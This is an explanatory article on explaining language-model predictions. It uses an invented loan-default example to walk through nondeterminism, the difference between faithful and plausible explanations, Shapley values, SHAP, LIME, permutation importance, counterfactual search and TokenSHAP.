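# Explaining the predictions of language models: feature importance scores and the models' own accounts

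## What does it mean to explain a prediction made by a language model?

A language model is a computer program that continues text using patterns learned from a huge amount of writing. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are chatbots built on such models. Firms also use language models to predict whether a borrower will repay, whether two customer records belong to the same person, or which department should handle a complaint. An explanation of a prediction is an account of what led the model to make it. A bank may need one to justify refusing a loan, and an engineer may need one to find a fault.

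A traditional credit scorecard's predictions are easy to explain. The scorecard adds up a handful of weighted facts, and anyone who can read the weights has the explanation. A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody can point to the one for income. People therefore mostly try to explain its predictions either by changing the input and measuring how the output changes, or by asking the model why it answered as it did.

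Suppose a lender screens loan applications with a language model. One applicant earns $24,000 a year, spends 45 percent of that income on debt, and has made three late payments in the past two years. The lender's software sends these facts to the model as text, and the model returns a probability of 0.62 that the applicant will default, meaning fail to repay the loan. The lender refuses anyone above 0.40, so it refuses this applicant. The figures are invented, but researchers have built systems that work much like this.

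### From a table row to a probability

A lender keeps its applications in a table, with one row per applicant, but a language model needs text. The text given to the model is called the prompt, and there are different ways to turn a row into one. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) uses records from the US lending platform LendingClub. Its template opens with an instruction, lists the name and value of each of 21 fields, and asks for a probability and a brief explanation in a format that software can read. It asks for the probability that the borrower repays in full, so a high number favors the applicant, whereas the lender above asks for the reverse. *TabXLLM* (2025), a method for training language models to predict from tables, writes each row as sentences such as "The ApplicantIncome is 5649". Its prompt then asks for written reasoning followed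 by a yes or no on whether the applicant gets the loan.

The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A token for Claude averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The model then computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. After a few rounds the reply contains "0.62", and the lender's software extracts the number.

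So the 0.62 is text that the model wrote, and it differs from the probabilities that the model computes over tokens. A model could be almost certain to write "0.62" even though 0.62 expresses considerable doubt about the borrower. The number also isn't derived from the lender's past loans, because AlMarri and colleagues used their language models "zero-shot", with instructions but no training on such data. The conventional model they used for comparison was trained on about 317,000 LendingClub loans.

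A prediction is easier to explain if the model gives a number instead of a yes or no. If the applicant's income rose to $27,000, the probability might fall from 0.62 to 0.58, but a yes-or-no answer might stay at "refuse" and make the change seem to have no effect.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A model that receives the same application twice may give a different answer the second time, such as 0.58. Much of this variation is deliberate. The model usually picks the next token at random, according to the probabilities it computes, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, which should make every run identical.

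In practice it does not, and Anthropic warns customers of this. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the cause to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracts 10<sup>20</sup>, it returns 0, because the 0.1 was lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10<sup>20</sup> from itself first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. The lender's result therefore depends slightly on how busy the server was.

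These differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model chooses when two are nearly tied, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, the problem is worst for models that reason at length before answering, because an early divergence has more text in which to grow. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) proposes reducing the problem by storing the model's weights in a compact 16-bit format but doing the arithmetic in 32 bits, which rounds less.

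A lender that rents its model can't apply that remedy, and with the newest models it can't always choose the temperature either. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells customers to leave the setting out of their requests. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires the same whenever the model reasons before answering, which GPT-6 Astra always does. Some of the cheaper GPT-6 models can run without reasoning, and they accept the setting when they do.

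Variation between runs matters for explanation because both approaches compare or interpret the model's outputs. Suppose the lender changes "three late payments" to "none" and the probability drops from 0.62 to 0.58. The change may have caused the drop, or a second run of the original prompt might have given 0.58 anyway. To find out, the lender has to run both versions several times and compare the averages. The model's stated reasons can vary too, as Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable*, so a single reply is weak evidence.

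### The basic terms

A **feature** is a piece of the input whose influence an analyst wants to measure. In the loan application, the features are income, debt ratio and late payments. In a customer's letter, they might be words or sentences. In a system that looks up documents before answering, each document might be a feature. The analyst decides how to divide the input into features.

An **attribution score** measures how much one feature raised or lowered a prediction. Many writers call these scores feature importance. Suppose the model gives a typical applicant 0.20. The scores for the refused applicant might then be +0.22 for the late payments, +0.13 for the debt ratio and +0.07 for the income. A reassuring fact, such as ten years in the same job, would get a negative score.

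Scores like these explain one prediction. A lender may also want to know how the model behaves overall, for instance that debt ratio affects its output more than any other field across all applications. A good explanation of the model's overall behavior can be a poor explanation of a single prediction, and vice versa. Few applicants have been bankrupt, so a bankruptcy field may have little effect on average but still decide the prediction for someone who has. AlMarri and colleagues list the two kinds of explanation as separate checks.

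A **model-agnostic method** produces explanations from only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on both language models and conventional credit models. The two best known, SHAP and LIME, run the model on many altered copies of the application and calculate scores from how the probability changes. The lender can then compare the language model's scores with the credit model's.

A **self-explanation** is a model's own statement, given on request, of why it produced an output. For the refused applicant, the model might write, "Three recent late payments and a heavy debt burden suggest a high risk of default." A self-explanation can also describe the model's overall behaviour. In a separate prompt, AlMarri and colleagues named one field at a time, without an applicant's data, and asked the model whether that field would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all. They treat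 everything in its replies as an unverified claim to check against SHAP.

A **chain of thought** is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In the loan case, it might begin by working out that debt takes $10,800 of the applicant's $24,000, then consider what the late payments add. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes its models as using this reasoning to break down the prompt and consider several approaches. Each token depends on the text before it, so a chain of thought can influence the probability that follows. An explanation written after the probability can't have influenced it, and in the template of AlMarri and colleagues the probability comes first. This is a reason to take more interest in the chain of thought, but it may still leave out something that mattered, because the model can also draw on the whole prompt when it writes its answer.

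A **counterfactual explanation** is a claim that a particular change to the input would reverse the prediction. An example is "With no late payments, the probability would have been 0.35, and the lender would have approved the loan." An analyst can find one by trying out changes, or the model can propose one. Either way, the lender can check it by giving the model the changed application.

### Faithful, plausible and correct

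The self-explanation above sounds like something a loan officer would write, but it may not describe what happened in the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers had too often conflated two properties of explanations. They call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the prediction.

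Suppose the model's explanation is that the applicant had late payments. The lender sets them to zero and runs the application several times, and the probability stays at 0.62. The lender then raises the income to $40,000, and the probability falls to 0.30. The explanation was plausible but unfaithful. Now suppose an engineer finds that the probability drops to 0.35 when the prompt gives the income as "24,000" instead of "24000". A loan officer would find it absurd to mark an applicant down because of a missing comma, but that explanation would be faithful, at least as far as it goes.

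Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about the first of these two failures. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because it gives the judge no reason to look further.

People's ratings of explanations therefore can't establish faithfulness, because the raters don't know how the model works. If they did, they wouldn't need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation's usefulness can't establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because the sensible-looking ones accompany the right answers, but the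 highlights would have nothing to do with what caused any prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed definition of faithfulness, only tests that rest on assumptions about how models work. One assumption is that a model that treats two similar inputs alike does so for similar reasons. Another is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently, which justifies deleting a part to see how the output changes. Independence may not hold even in the loan example, since late payments might count heavily against someone on a low income and hardly at all against someone rich. Herrewijnen and colleagues think the assumptions fail for language models in particular. Removing a comma can change an answer, and a model may keep giving the same answer from what it learned in training after the evidence is removed from the prompt.

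Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that it is more practical to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and kind of input than to demand perfect faithfulness. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will misdescribe some cases, and a demand for perfection would rule out every method. A lender could reasonably accept scores for salaried applicants, if they are dependable there, and distrust them for the self-employed.

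Whether the prediction is correct is a separate question. One repaid loan does not show that 0.62 was wrong. The number is wrong if, among many applicants like this one, far fewer than 62 percent default. Suppose it is wrong because of the prompt: the lender's table stores monthly income, the prompt reads "Income: 2000", and the model treats this as annual income. A faithful explanation would put nearly all the weight on income, and the loan officer would check that field and see that the unit is missing. A plausible story about late payments would not help the officer find the error. Such mistakes are easy to make. The *TabXLLM* template, for example, gives an income of 5649 and a loan amount of 44.0 with no unit for either. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg insist that a method should explain wrong predictions as readily as right ones. A test that rewards explanations for matching what a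 human expert would have said instead favours explanations of what the model should have done.

### What a firm can see from outside

Many firms can use a model only through an API (application programming interface), which sends a prompt to the vendor's servers and returns a reply. The vendor keeps the weights and the intermediate calculations. OpenAI doesn't return the probabilities of individual tokens when a GPT-6 model reasons before answering. The chain of thought may also be unavailable. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the API never returns the raw reasoning of those models, which came out in June 2026. Customers can request a summary, but they don't get one by default.

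A user can still submit a different application and see how the prediction changes, or ask the model to explain its prediction. A third approach, studying the model's internal workings, generally requires access to its weights and, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note, considerable expertise. Firms can download some models and run them on their own machines. AlMarri and colleagues did this with three models, but they used SHAP and self-explanations, both of which would have worked through an API.

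Banks face this difficulty more than most, because their supervisors generally expect them to be able to explain the models behind important decisions. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, finds that this is harder when the model was bought from another company, and that there is no common definition of what a bank must be able to do. US agencies define explainability as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs", which is close to what attribution scores try to measure. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, wants the people affected by an outcome to be able to understand how the system arrived at it, from information that is easy to follow. A table of scores might satisfy the US definition even if a refused applicant could not understand it. A fluent paragraph from the model would be easy to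 follow, but it would meet the OECD's definition only if it were also faithful.

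## How do Shapley values and LIME work out what each input contributed?

The simplest way to measure a feature's influence is to remove it and see how much the prediction changes. This works badly when one feature's effect depends on another, as in most lending decisions, where heavy debt is more worrying if the borrower earns little. When a prediction depends on two features together, an analyst needs a rule for dividing the effect between them. Shapley values and LIME use different rules, so they can give different scores for the same prediction.

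Suppose the lender also uses its language model for car loans, on which fewer borrowers default. An applicant earns $30,000 a year, spends 40 percent of it on debt and has made two late payments. The model returns a default probability of 0.52, and the lender again refuses anyone above 0.40. An analyst records the model's probability for every combination of hidden and visible facts. These figures are invented too.

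| Facts the model has | Default probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Income | 0.16 |
| Debt | 0.20 |
| Late payments | 0.22 |
| Income and debt | 0.34 |
| Income and late payments | 0.30 |
| Debt and late payments | 0.36 |
| All three | 0.52 |

Together the three facts raise the probability by 0.42, from 0.10 to 0.52. The analyst wants to know how much of that rise is due to each fact.

### Why removing one feature at a time fails

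Without the income, the probability is 0.36, so removing it lowers the prediction by 0.16. Removing the debt lowers it by 0.22, and removing the late payments by 0.18. The three reductions add up to 0.56, but the rise to be explained is only 0.42.

The surplus comes from counting some effects twice. On its own, income adds 0.06 to the starting probability, and debt adds 0.10. Together they add 0.24, which is 0.08 more than the sum of their separate effects. Income and late payments also add an extra 0.02 as a pair, and debt and late payments an extra 0.04. The separate effects of the three facts total 0.28 and the pair effects total 0.14, which makes 0.42. But removing income also removes the 0.08 it shares with debt, and removing debt removes the same 0.08 again. Adding up the effects of removing each fact therefore counts every pair effect twice, which gives 0.28 + 0.14 + 0.14 = 0.56.

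Removal can also give a feature too little credit. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes traders who each own one glove. A pair sells for $1 and an odd glove is worthless. Suppose two traders have right gloves and one has a left glove. If either owner of a right glove leaves, the others can still sell a pair, so removal gives each right glove a value of zero, even though every pair needs one. Similarly, if a loan application states the same income by the month and by the year, removal could give both figures no credit, even if the prediction depends on income.

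### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley wanted to know how much taking part in a game is worth to each player when players gain by cooperating. He published his answer in 1953 in *A value for n-person games*, but the form he gave it in 1967 is the easiest to follow. The players arrive one at a time in a random order, and each receives whatever their arrival adds to the group's earnings. A player's value is the average of that amount over all possible orders. Suppose one player has a left glove, two others each have a right glove, and a pair is worth $1. The left glove adds $1 unless its owner arrives first, so it is worth about 67 cents. A right glove adds $1 only if its owner arrives after the left glove and before the other right one, which happens in one order out of six, so each right glove is worth about 17 cents.

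To explain a prediction, the analyst treats the features as the players and the model's output as the earnings. The analyst can add the three facts about the car loan applicant in six different orders.

| Order of arrival | Income adds | Debt adds | Late payments add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, late payments | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Income, late payments, debt | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Debt, income, late payments | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
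| Debt, late payments, income | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Late payments, income, debt | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Late payments, debt, income | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

Every row adds up to 0.42, so the averages do too. Debt has the highest score, although late payments have a larger effect on their own (0.12 against 0.10). This is because debt also makes the other facts look worse. Its score is its own 0.10, plus half of the 0.08 it shares with income and half of the 0.04 it shares with late payments.

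Listing the orders becomes tedious with more features, and the usual formula groups them:

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φ<sub>i</sub> is the Shapley value of feature i, and M is the number of features. The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only those features. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the second is how much the output changes when i is added to S. For income, that share is 1/3 when income comes first, 1/6 when only debt comes before it, 1/6 when only late payments do, and 1/3 when both do. The income score is therefore 0.06/3 + 0.14/6 + 0.08/6 + 0.16/3, which is 0.11.

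The main argument for this formula is that no other has the four properties that Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, lists as efficiency, symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity. Efficiency means that the scores add up to the whole rise, which removal failed to achieve. Symmetry means that two features get the same score if they always add the same amount. A null player is a feature that never changes the output, such as a phone number that the model ignores, and it gets zero. (Shapley's original list had only three axioms, because efficiency, in the version that Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, gives, also covers null players.)

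Additivity means that if two games are added together, each player's value in the combined game is the sum of its values in the two games. For example, if a lender runs its model twice on every version of the application and averages the probabilities, each input's score for the averaged probability is the average of its scores for the two runs.

The four properties allow only one way to divide the 0.42 once the analyst has the eight probabilities, but they don't determine how to obtain those probabilities. Another way of hiding the income might produce a different table. Also, not everyone needs a single number for each feature. A loan officer might learn more from hearing that income and debt are worse in combination, which the scores of 0.11 and 0.16 don't show.

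### From Shapley values to SHAP

Shapley values were already in use for explaining predictions when Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP. They observed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain a prediction with the same kind of simple model:

g(z′) = φ<sub>0</sub> + φ<sub>1</sub>z′<sub>1</sub> + … + φ<sub>M</sub>z′<sub>M</sub>

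Each z′<sub>i</sub> is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. The explanation starts from φ<sub>0</sub>, the prediction with no features, and adds one score for each feature that is present. For the car loan, the sum is 0.10 + 0.11 + 0.16 + 0.15 = 0.52.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values give such an explanation three properties. Local accuracy, like efficiency, requires the scores to add up to the actual prediction. Missingness requires a feature that was missing from the original input to score zero. Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall if a new version of the model makes the feature add at least as much as before in every combination. A lender comparing this year's model with last year's would want this property. The proof builds on *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, in which Young replaced additivity and the null player axiom with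 a condition similar to consistency.

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people find this way of dividing credit reasonable. In one story, a patient's sickness score is 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. Participants divided the 2 between the symptoms. Scoring each symptom by removing it would give −3, because the score rises from 2 to 5 when either one is removed. The Shapley value of each symptom is 1, the average of the 5 it adds if it comes first and the −3 it adds if it comes second. In this test and a similar one about sharing prize money, people agreed much more with SHAP than with the rival methods. But the participants knew how the scores worked and judged only the rule for sharing credit, so the test can't show that an analyst has measured a language model's behavior correctly.

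### What stands in for an absent feature

Most prediction models need a value in every field, so the analyst can't just leave out the late payments. The usual solution, according to the documentation for SHAP's software library, is to fill the gap with values from a background dataset, a collection of reference cases. These substitute values are called the **baseline**.

The 0.34 in the table, for an application with only income and debt, is an average of the model's outputs. To calculate it, the analyst might choose five past applicants as the background, four with no late payments and one with a single late payment. The software makes five copies of the application, each with the same $30,000 income and 40 percent debt ratio but with the number of late payments taken from a different past applicant. If the model returns 0.32 for each of the four copies with no late payments and 0.42 for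 the copy with one, the average is 0.34.

When every feature is absent, the copies are identical to the five past applicants, and the model's average prediction for them is 0.10. The Shapley values therefore account for the difference between this applicant's 0.52 and the reference applicants' average of 0.10. A different reference group would change this comparison and probably the scores.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP more strictly. If only the income is known, their definition uses the expected prediction for people with that income, so the stand-in debts come from people who earn about $30,000. This expectation is difficult to estimate, so in practice they assume that the features are independent and draw the stand-ins from everybody. This can create implausible applicants, such as someone who earns $30,000 but has the loan payments of a millionaire.

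### How to avoid trying every combination

The number of combinations doubles with each added feature. Three features have 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 combinations, and the 21 features in the LendingClub study by AlMarri and colleagues have 2<sup>21</sup>, or 2,097,152. With five stand-in rows for each combination, calculating exact scores for one applicant would take more than ten million calls to the language model. By default, the R function *permshap* calculates exact values for up to eight features and uses sampling when there are more.

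Permutation sampling uses a few randomly chosen orders instead of all of them. An order of 21 features requires only 22 combinations, which are the empty one and one more for each feature added. The software can reuse each output, because the probability after adding one feature is also the probability before adding the next.

SHAP's version runs through each order forwards and then backwards. Suppose it picks the order income, debt, late payments for the car loan. Going forwards, income adds 0.06, debt 0.18 and late payments 0.18. Going backwards, income adds 0.16, debt 0.14 and late payments 0.12. The averages are 0.11, 0.16 and 0.15. These are exactly the Shapley values, although SHAP has tried only one of the three possible pairs of orders. According to SHAP's documentation, one pair is enough when features interact at most two at a time, as in this example. When three or more features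 have a joint effect, the result is an estimate that improves with more orders.

SHAP's *Permutation explainer* points out that the scores add up to the right total no matter how few orders the analyst tries. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the individual scores are accurate.

AlMarri and colleagues give a formula for the cost:

calls ≈ K × T × (M + 1) × B

K is the number of predictions to explain, T the number of orders, M the number of features and B the number of stand-in rows. They used four orders and five rows, each the center of a cluster of similar records. With 21 features, that makes 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 calls per prediction. The true figure may be nearer 880, because SHAP's documentation counts 2 × (M + 1) combinations for each order, to cover going through it forwards and then backwards. They explained 250 of the 79,200 loans in their test set. Explaining all of them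 would have taken about 35 million calls, even at 440 per prediction.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee devised, turns the problem into a regression. It tries a selection of combinations and looks for the scores that come closest to reproducing the model's outputs. More precisely, it minimizes

Σ<sub>S</sub> π(S) × [ v(S) − φ<sub>0</sub> − Σ<sub>i in S</sub> φ<sub>i</sub> ]<sup>2</sup>

The square bracket is the gap between the model's output for a combination and the sum of the scores. The weight π(S), known as the Shapley kernel, decides how much each gap matters:

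π(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

C(M, |S|) is the number of combinations of that size. The empty and full combinations have infinite weight, so the explanation has to match both exactly. Among the rest, the smallest and largest combinations have the most weight. With 21 features, a combination of one feature has about 92,000 times the weight of a combination of ten. The reason, according to the documentation of Alibi, another explanation library, is that a feature's effect is easiest to see when it is the only one present or the only one absent.

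With three features, all combinations of one or two have the same weight. The best score for income is then 0.11 again, halfway between the 0.06 it adds on its own and the 0.16 lost when it is removed. Lundberg and Lee proved that this weighting always gives the Shapley values if the regression includes every combination. If it includes only some of them, the results are estimates.

AlMarri and colleagues estimate that KernelSHAP needs about B × M<sup>2</sup> calls per prediction, or 5 × 21<sup>2</sup> = 2,205, five times as many as permutation sampling. That ratio depends heavily on the settings. SHAP's default for KernelSHAP is 2M + 2,048 samples, which is 2,090 for 21 features and hardly grows with M, and the user can choose another number. Lundberg and Lee had found that KernelSHAP needed fewer model calls than sampling, but they compared it with an older procedure that estimated each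 feature separately.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME a year before SHAP. Its name stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A short stretch of a curve looks almost straight, and LIME relies on the hope that a complicated model likewise behaves simply around any one input. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of features absent.
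2. Run the model on every copy and record its outputs.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a simple model to the weighted results, and use its coefficients as the attribution scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole task as

ξ(x) = argmin<sub>g</sub> [ L(f, g, π<sub>x</sub>) + Ω(g) ]

The explanation ξ(x) is the simple model g that makes the sum in brackets as small as possible. L measures how badly g imitates the original model f near the input x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. For linear models, L is a weighted sum of squared errors:

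L = Σ<sub>z</sub> π<sub>x</sub>(z) × [ f(z) − g(z′) ]<sup>2</sup>, with π<sub>x</sub>(z) = exp( −D(x, z)<sup>2</sup> / σ<sup>2</sup> )

Each z is an altered copy, and z′ records in ones and zeros which features the copy keeps. D is the distance between the copy and the original. The width σ controls how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. To keep explanations short, Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most K features. They choose these with Lasso, a form of regression that drops weak predictors, and then fit the coefficients by least squares.

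With only three facts, the analyst can try each of the eight combinations once. Suppose the weight halves with every fact removed, from 1 for the original application to 1/2 for each copy missing one fact, and so on. The best-fitting linear model starts at about 0.04 and adds 0.13 for income, 0.18 for debt and 0.16 for late payments. It predicts 0.50 for the full application, slightly less than the true 0.52, because LIME finds the best overall fit, which doesn't have to match any single prediction exactly.

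| Method | Question | Income | Debt | Late payments | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature | How far would the prediction fall without this fact? | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Shapley values | What is this fact's share of the difference from the baseline? | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| LIME | How much does this fact add in the linear model that best fits nearby cases? | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.47 |

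The LIME scores depend on the width σ. If σ is very small, only the copies missing a single fact matter, and the scores approach those from removal. If σ is very large, all eight combinations count equally, and in this example the scores equal the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's users choose such settings by rule of thumb, and that the results can violate local accuracy or consistency. This criticism is fair if the analyst wants to divide up a difference, but a narrow width may be sensible for someone who wants to know how the model treats slightly different applications.

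The linear model that LIME fits can also predict impossible probabilities, such as a 1.05 probability of default. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes fitting LIME to log-odds instead, a scale for probabilities that has no upper or lower limit. The scores then no longer show how far the probability moves, which is what most loan officers would want to know.

LIME has exposed faults in models. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy on unseen messages. For one message, LIME's top words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. The program had learned a quirk of the message headers that would be useless elsewhere,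 and this could not be seen from its accuracy.

The same paper describes two ways LIME can fail. If the model's behavior is far from linear even close to the input, no linear explanation will be faithful, although the analyst can measure how well g fits the altered copies and report that with the scores. The choice of features can also hide the cause of a prediction. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, scores for separate patches of the picture won't reveal it.

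The amount of computation matters more for language models than for the programs LIME was first used to explain. Ribeiro and colleagues report that 5,000 altered copies took under three seconds on a laptop for a conventional model made of 1,000 decision trees. For a language model, 5,000 copies means 5,000 calls, more than eleven times the 440 that AlMarri and colleagues count for permutation sampling. An analyst can use fewer copies, but the scores will vary more between attempts.

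### Permutation importance

An analyst who wants to know which fields matter across all applicants can use permutation importance, which measures how much the model's accuracy depends on each field. Seldon's *Permutation Importance*, a software guide, traces the method to a 2001 paper by Breiman.

The analyst takes past loans with known outcomes and checks how many the model predicts correctly. The analyst then shuffles the debt ratio column, so that each application receives somebody else's debt ratio but keeps its other facts, and runs the model again. If the model gets 80 percent of 1,000 loans right with the real debt ratios and 74 percent with the shuffled ones, the importance of debt is 6 percentage points. Doing this once for each of 21 fields takes 22,000 calls, including the 1,000 for the original table. Permutation sampling for Shapley values has a similar name, but it shuffles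 the order in which features are added, without changing the applicants' records.

Because permutation importance measures accuracy, it can miss a field that changes predictions without making them more accurate. Suppose the model gives some people lower scores because of their first names, which have no bearing on repayment. Shuffling the names would change many predictions but leave accuracy about the same, so the permutation importance of names would be close to zero. An analyst looking for this kind of influence should calculate Shapley values for many applicants and average their absolute values. This calculation also doesn't require knowing who repaid.

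### Searching for a counterfactual

The refused applicant may care less about shares of 0.42 than about what would have led to an approval. A counterfactual search answers that by looking for the smallest change to the application that brings the probability down to the lender's limit:

minimize d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≤ 0.40

Here x is the real application, x′ is a changed version, f is the model's output and d measures how different the two versions are. The software proposes changes, runs the model on each changed application, discards those whose probability is still above 0.40 and keeps the one closest to the original. It can try a grid of values if there are only a few fields, but with 21 it might repeatedly change whichever field lowers the probability most until the prediction flips, then undo any unnecessary changes.

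For the car loan, one late payment instead of two gives 0.42, which is still a refusal, while none gives 0.32. Suppose the search also finds that either cutting the debt ratio from 40 to 25 percent or raising the income from $30,000 to $50,000 gives 0.39. To decide which change is smaller, the analyst has to compare percentage points with dollars. A common solution is to divide each change by the typical difference between applicants. If that is 10 points for debt and $25,000 for income, the debt change counts as 1.5 and the income change as 0.8, so the search would return the higher income, even though debt has the higher Shapley value. The applicant might find it easier to pay off a debt than to earn another $20,000, so it is often more helpful to offer several options than only the nearest. The analyst may also exclude late payments from the search, since nobody can undo them.

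The search has already run the model on any counterfactual it returns, so the change reversed the prediction at least once. But 0.39 is so close to the limit that the lender should repeat the run before promising anything.

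## How are these methods applied to a model that reads and writes text?

A conventional credit model takes a fixed set of fields and returns a number. A language model may read a letter and write a reply, so an analyst has to decide what counts as a feature, how to remove it, and which number to explain. These decisions can change which word gets the highest importance score.

### Three choices

Suppose a bank's model reads "My card was not stolen" and answers "Do not block the card." An analyst wants to know how much "not" and "stolen" each contributed to the answer. The table shows invented scores from removing one word at a time.

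| How the analyst removes the word | Number to explain | Score for "not" | Score for "stolen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Probability of the original answer | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Put a blank in its place | Probability of the original answer | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Delete it | Log-probability of the original answer | 3.81 | 1.10 |
| Delete it | Similarity of the new answer to the original | 0.23 | 0.66 |
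| Delete it | Stated probability that the card needs blocking | −0.92 | −0.35 |

In the first row, the probability that the model writes "Do not block the card" is 0.90 for the full message, 0.02 without "not" and 0.30 without "stolen". Deleting "not" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Replacing "not" with a blank indicates that something is missing, so the probability falls only to 0.40, and "stolen" now has the higher score.

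The scores also depend on the choice of features. If the analyst treats "not stolen" as one feature, deleting it leaves "My card was", and the probability falls to 0.25. The phrase scores 0.65, less than "not" alone. Tokens can be too small to be useful features, because a model may split "24,000" into pieces that mean little separately. In a long prompt, sentences or whole documents are often more practical features.

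The probability of a long answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which soon becomes tiny, so analysts usually take logarithms. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, average them over the answer:

S(x) = (1/ℓ) × Σ<sub>t</sub> log p(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>t−1</sub>)

Here x is the altered prompt and y<sub>1</sub> to y<sub>ℓ</sub> are the tokens of the original answer. The software supplies the original answer and reads off how likely each of its tokens would have been given the altered prompt, so the model doesn't write a new answer.

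The similarity score in the fourth row compares the words of two answers. Without "not", the model writes "Block the card", which shares three words with the original answer and so counts as similar, even though it reverses the advice. Without "stolen", the model writes "Please say what happened to the card", which shares only two. As a result, "stolen" scores almost three times as much as "not".

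For the last row, the analyst prompts the model to write a probability that the card needs blocking. It writes 0.05 for the full message, 0.97 without "not" and 0.40 without "stolen". The word "stolen" therefore lowers the probability, but only because "not" comes before it.

### TokenSHAP

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) uses the similarity of answers, so it works with any model that returns text. It has six steps:

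1. Split the prompt into n words or tokens, and record the model's answer to the full prompt.
2. Make n shorter prompts, each with one word missing.
3. Add a random sample of other shortened prompts. A setting called the sampling ratio decides how many.
4. Run the model on each prompt and measure how similar the answer is to the original one. The measure, TF-IDF similarity, counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight.
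5. Score each word by the average similarity for prompts that contain it, minus the average for prompts that don't.
6. Rescale the scores so that users can compare them across prompts.

(Anyone implementing this should follow the description and not the printed pseudocode, which takes a minimum in step 3 and so never adds any random prompts.)

Step 5 takes a plain difference of averages, whereas the Shapley formula weights combinations by size. If the analyst tries every combination, step 5 gives the Banzhaf value, a measure from the study of voting. For the car loan in the previous section, both methods give 0.11, 0.16 and 0.15, because those facts interact only in pairs. The methods differ when three or more features matter jointly. Suppose the model gives its original answer only if three particular words are all present. The Shapley value gives each word a third of the credit, while the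 difference of averages gives each a quarter and leaves the last quarter unassigned.

With a low sampling ratio, the scores are further from Shapley values. Suppose a prompt has three words, and deleting them one at a time gives similarities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9. If the software tries no other deletions, the first word scores (0.7 + 0.9)/2 − 0.2 = 0.60, and the others score −0.15 and −0.45. These scores always add up to zero before rescaling, so some words get negative scores even if every deletion made the answer less similar. The ranking is the same as for simple removal.

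Horovicz and Goldshmidt found that extra random prompts began to improve accuracy only at a sampling ratio of about 0.4. That ratio requires about 400 calls to the model for a ten-word prompt and about 400,000 for a twenty-word prompt.

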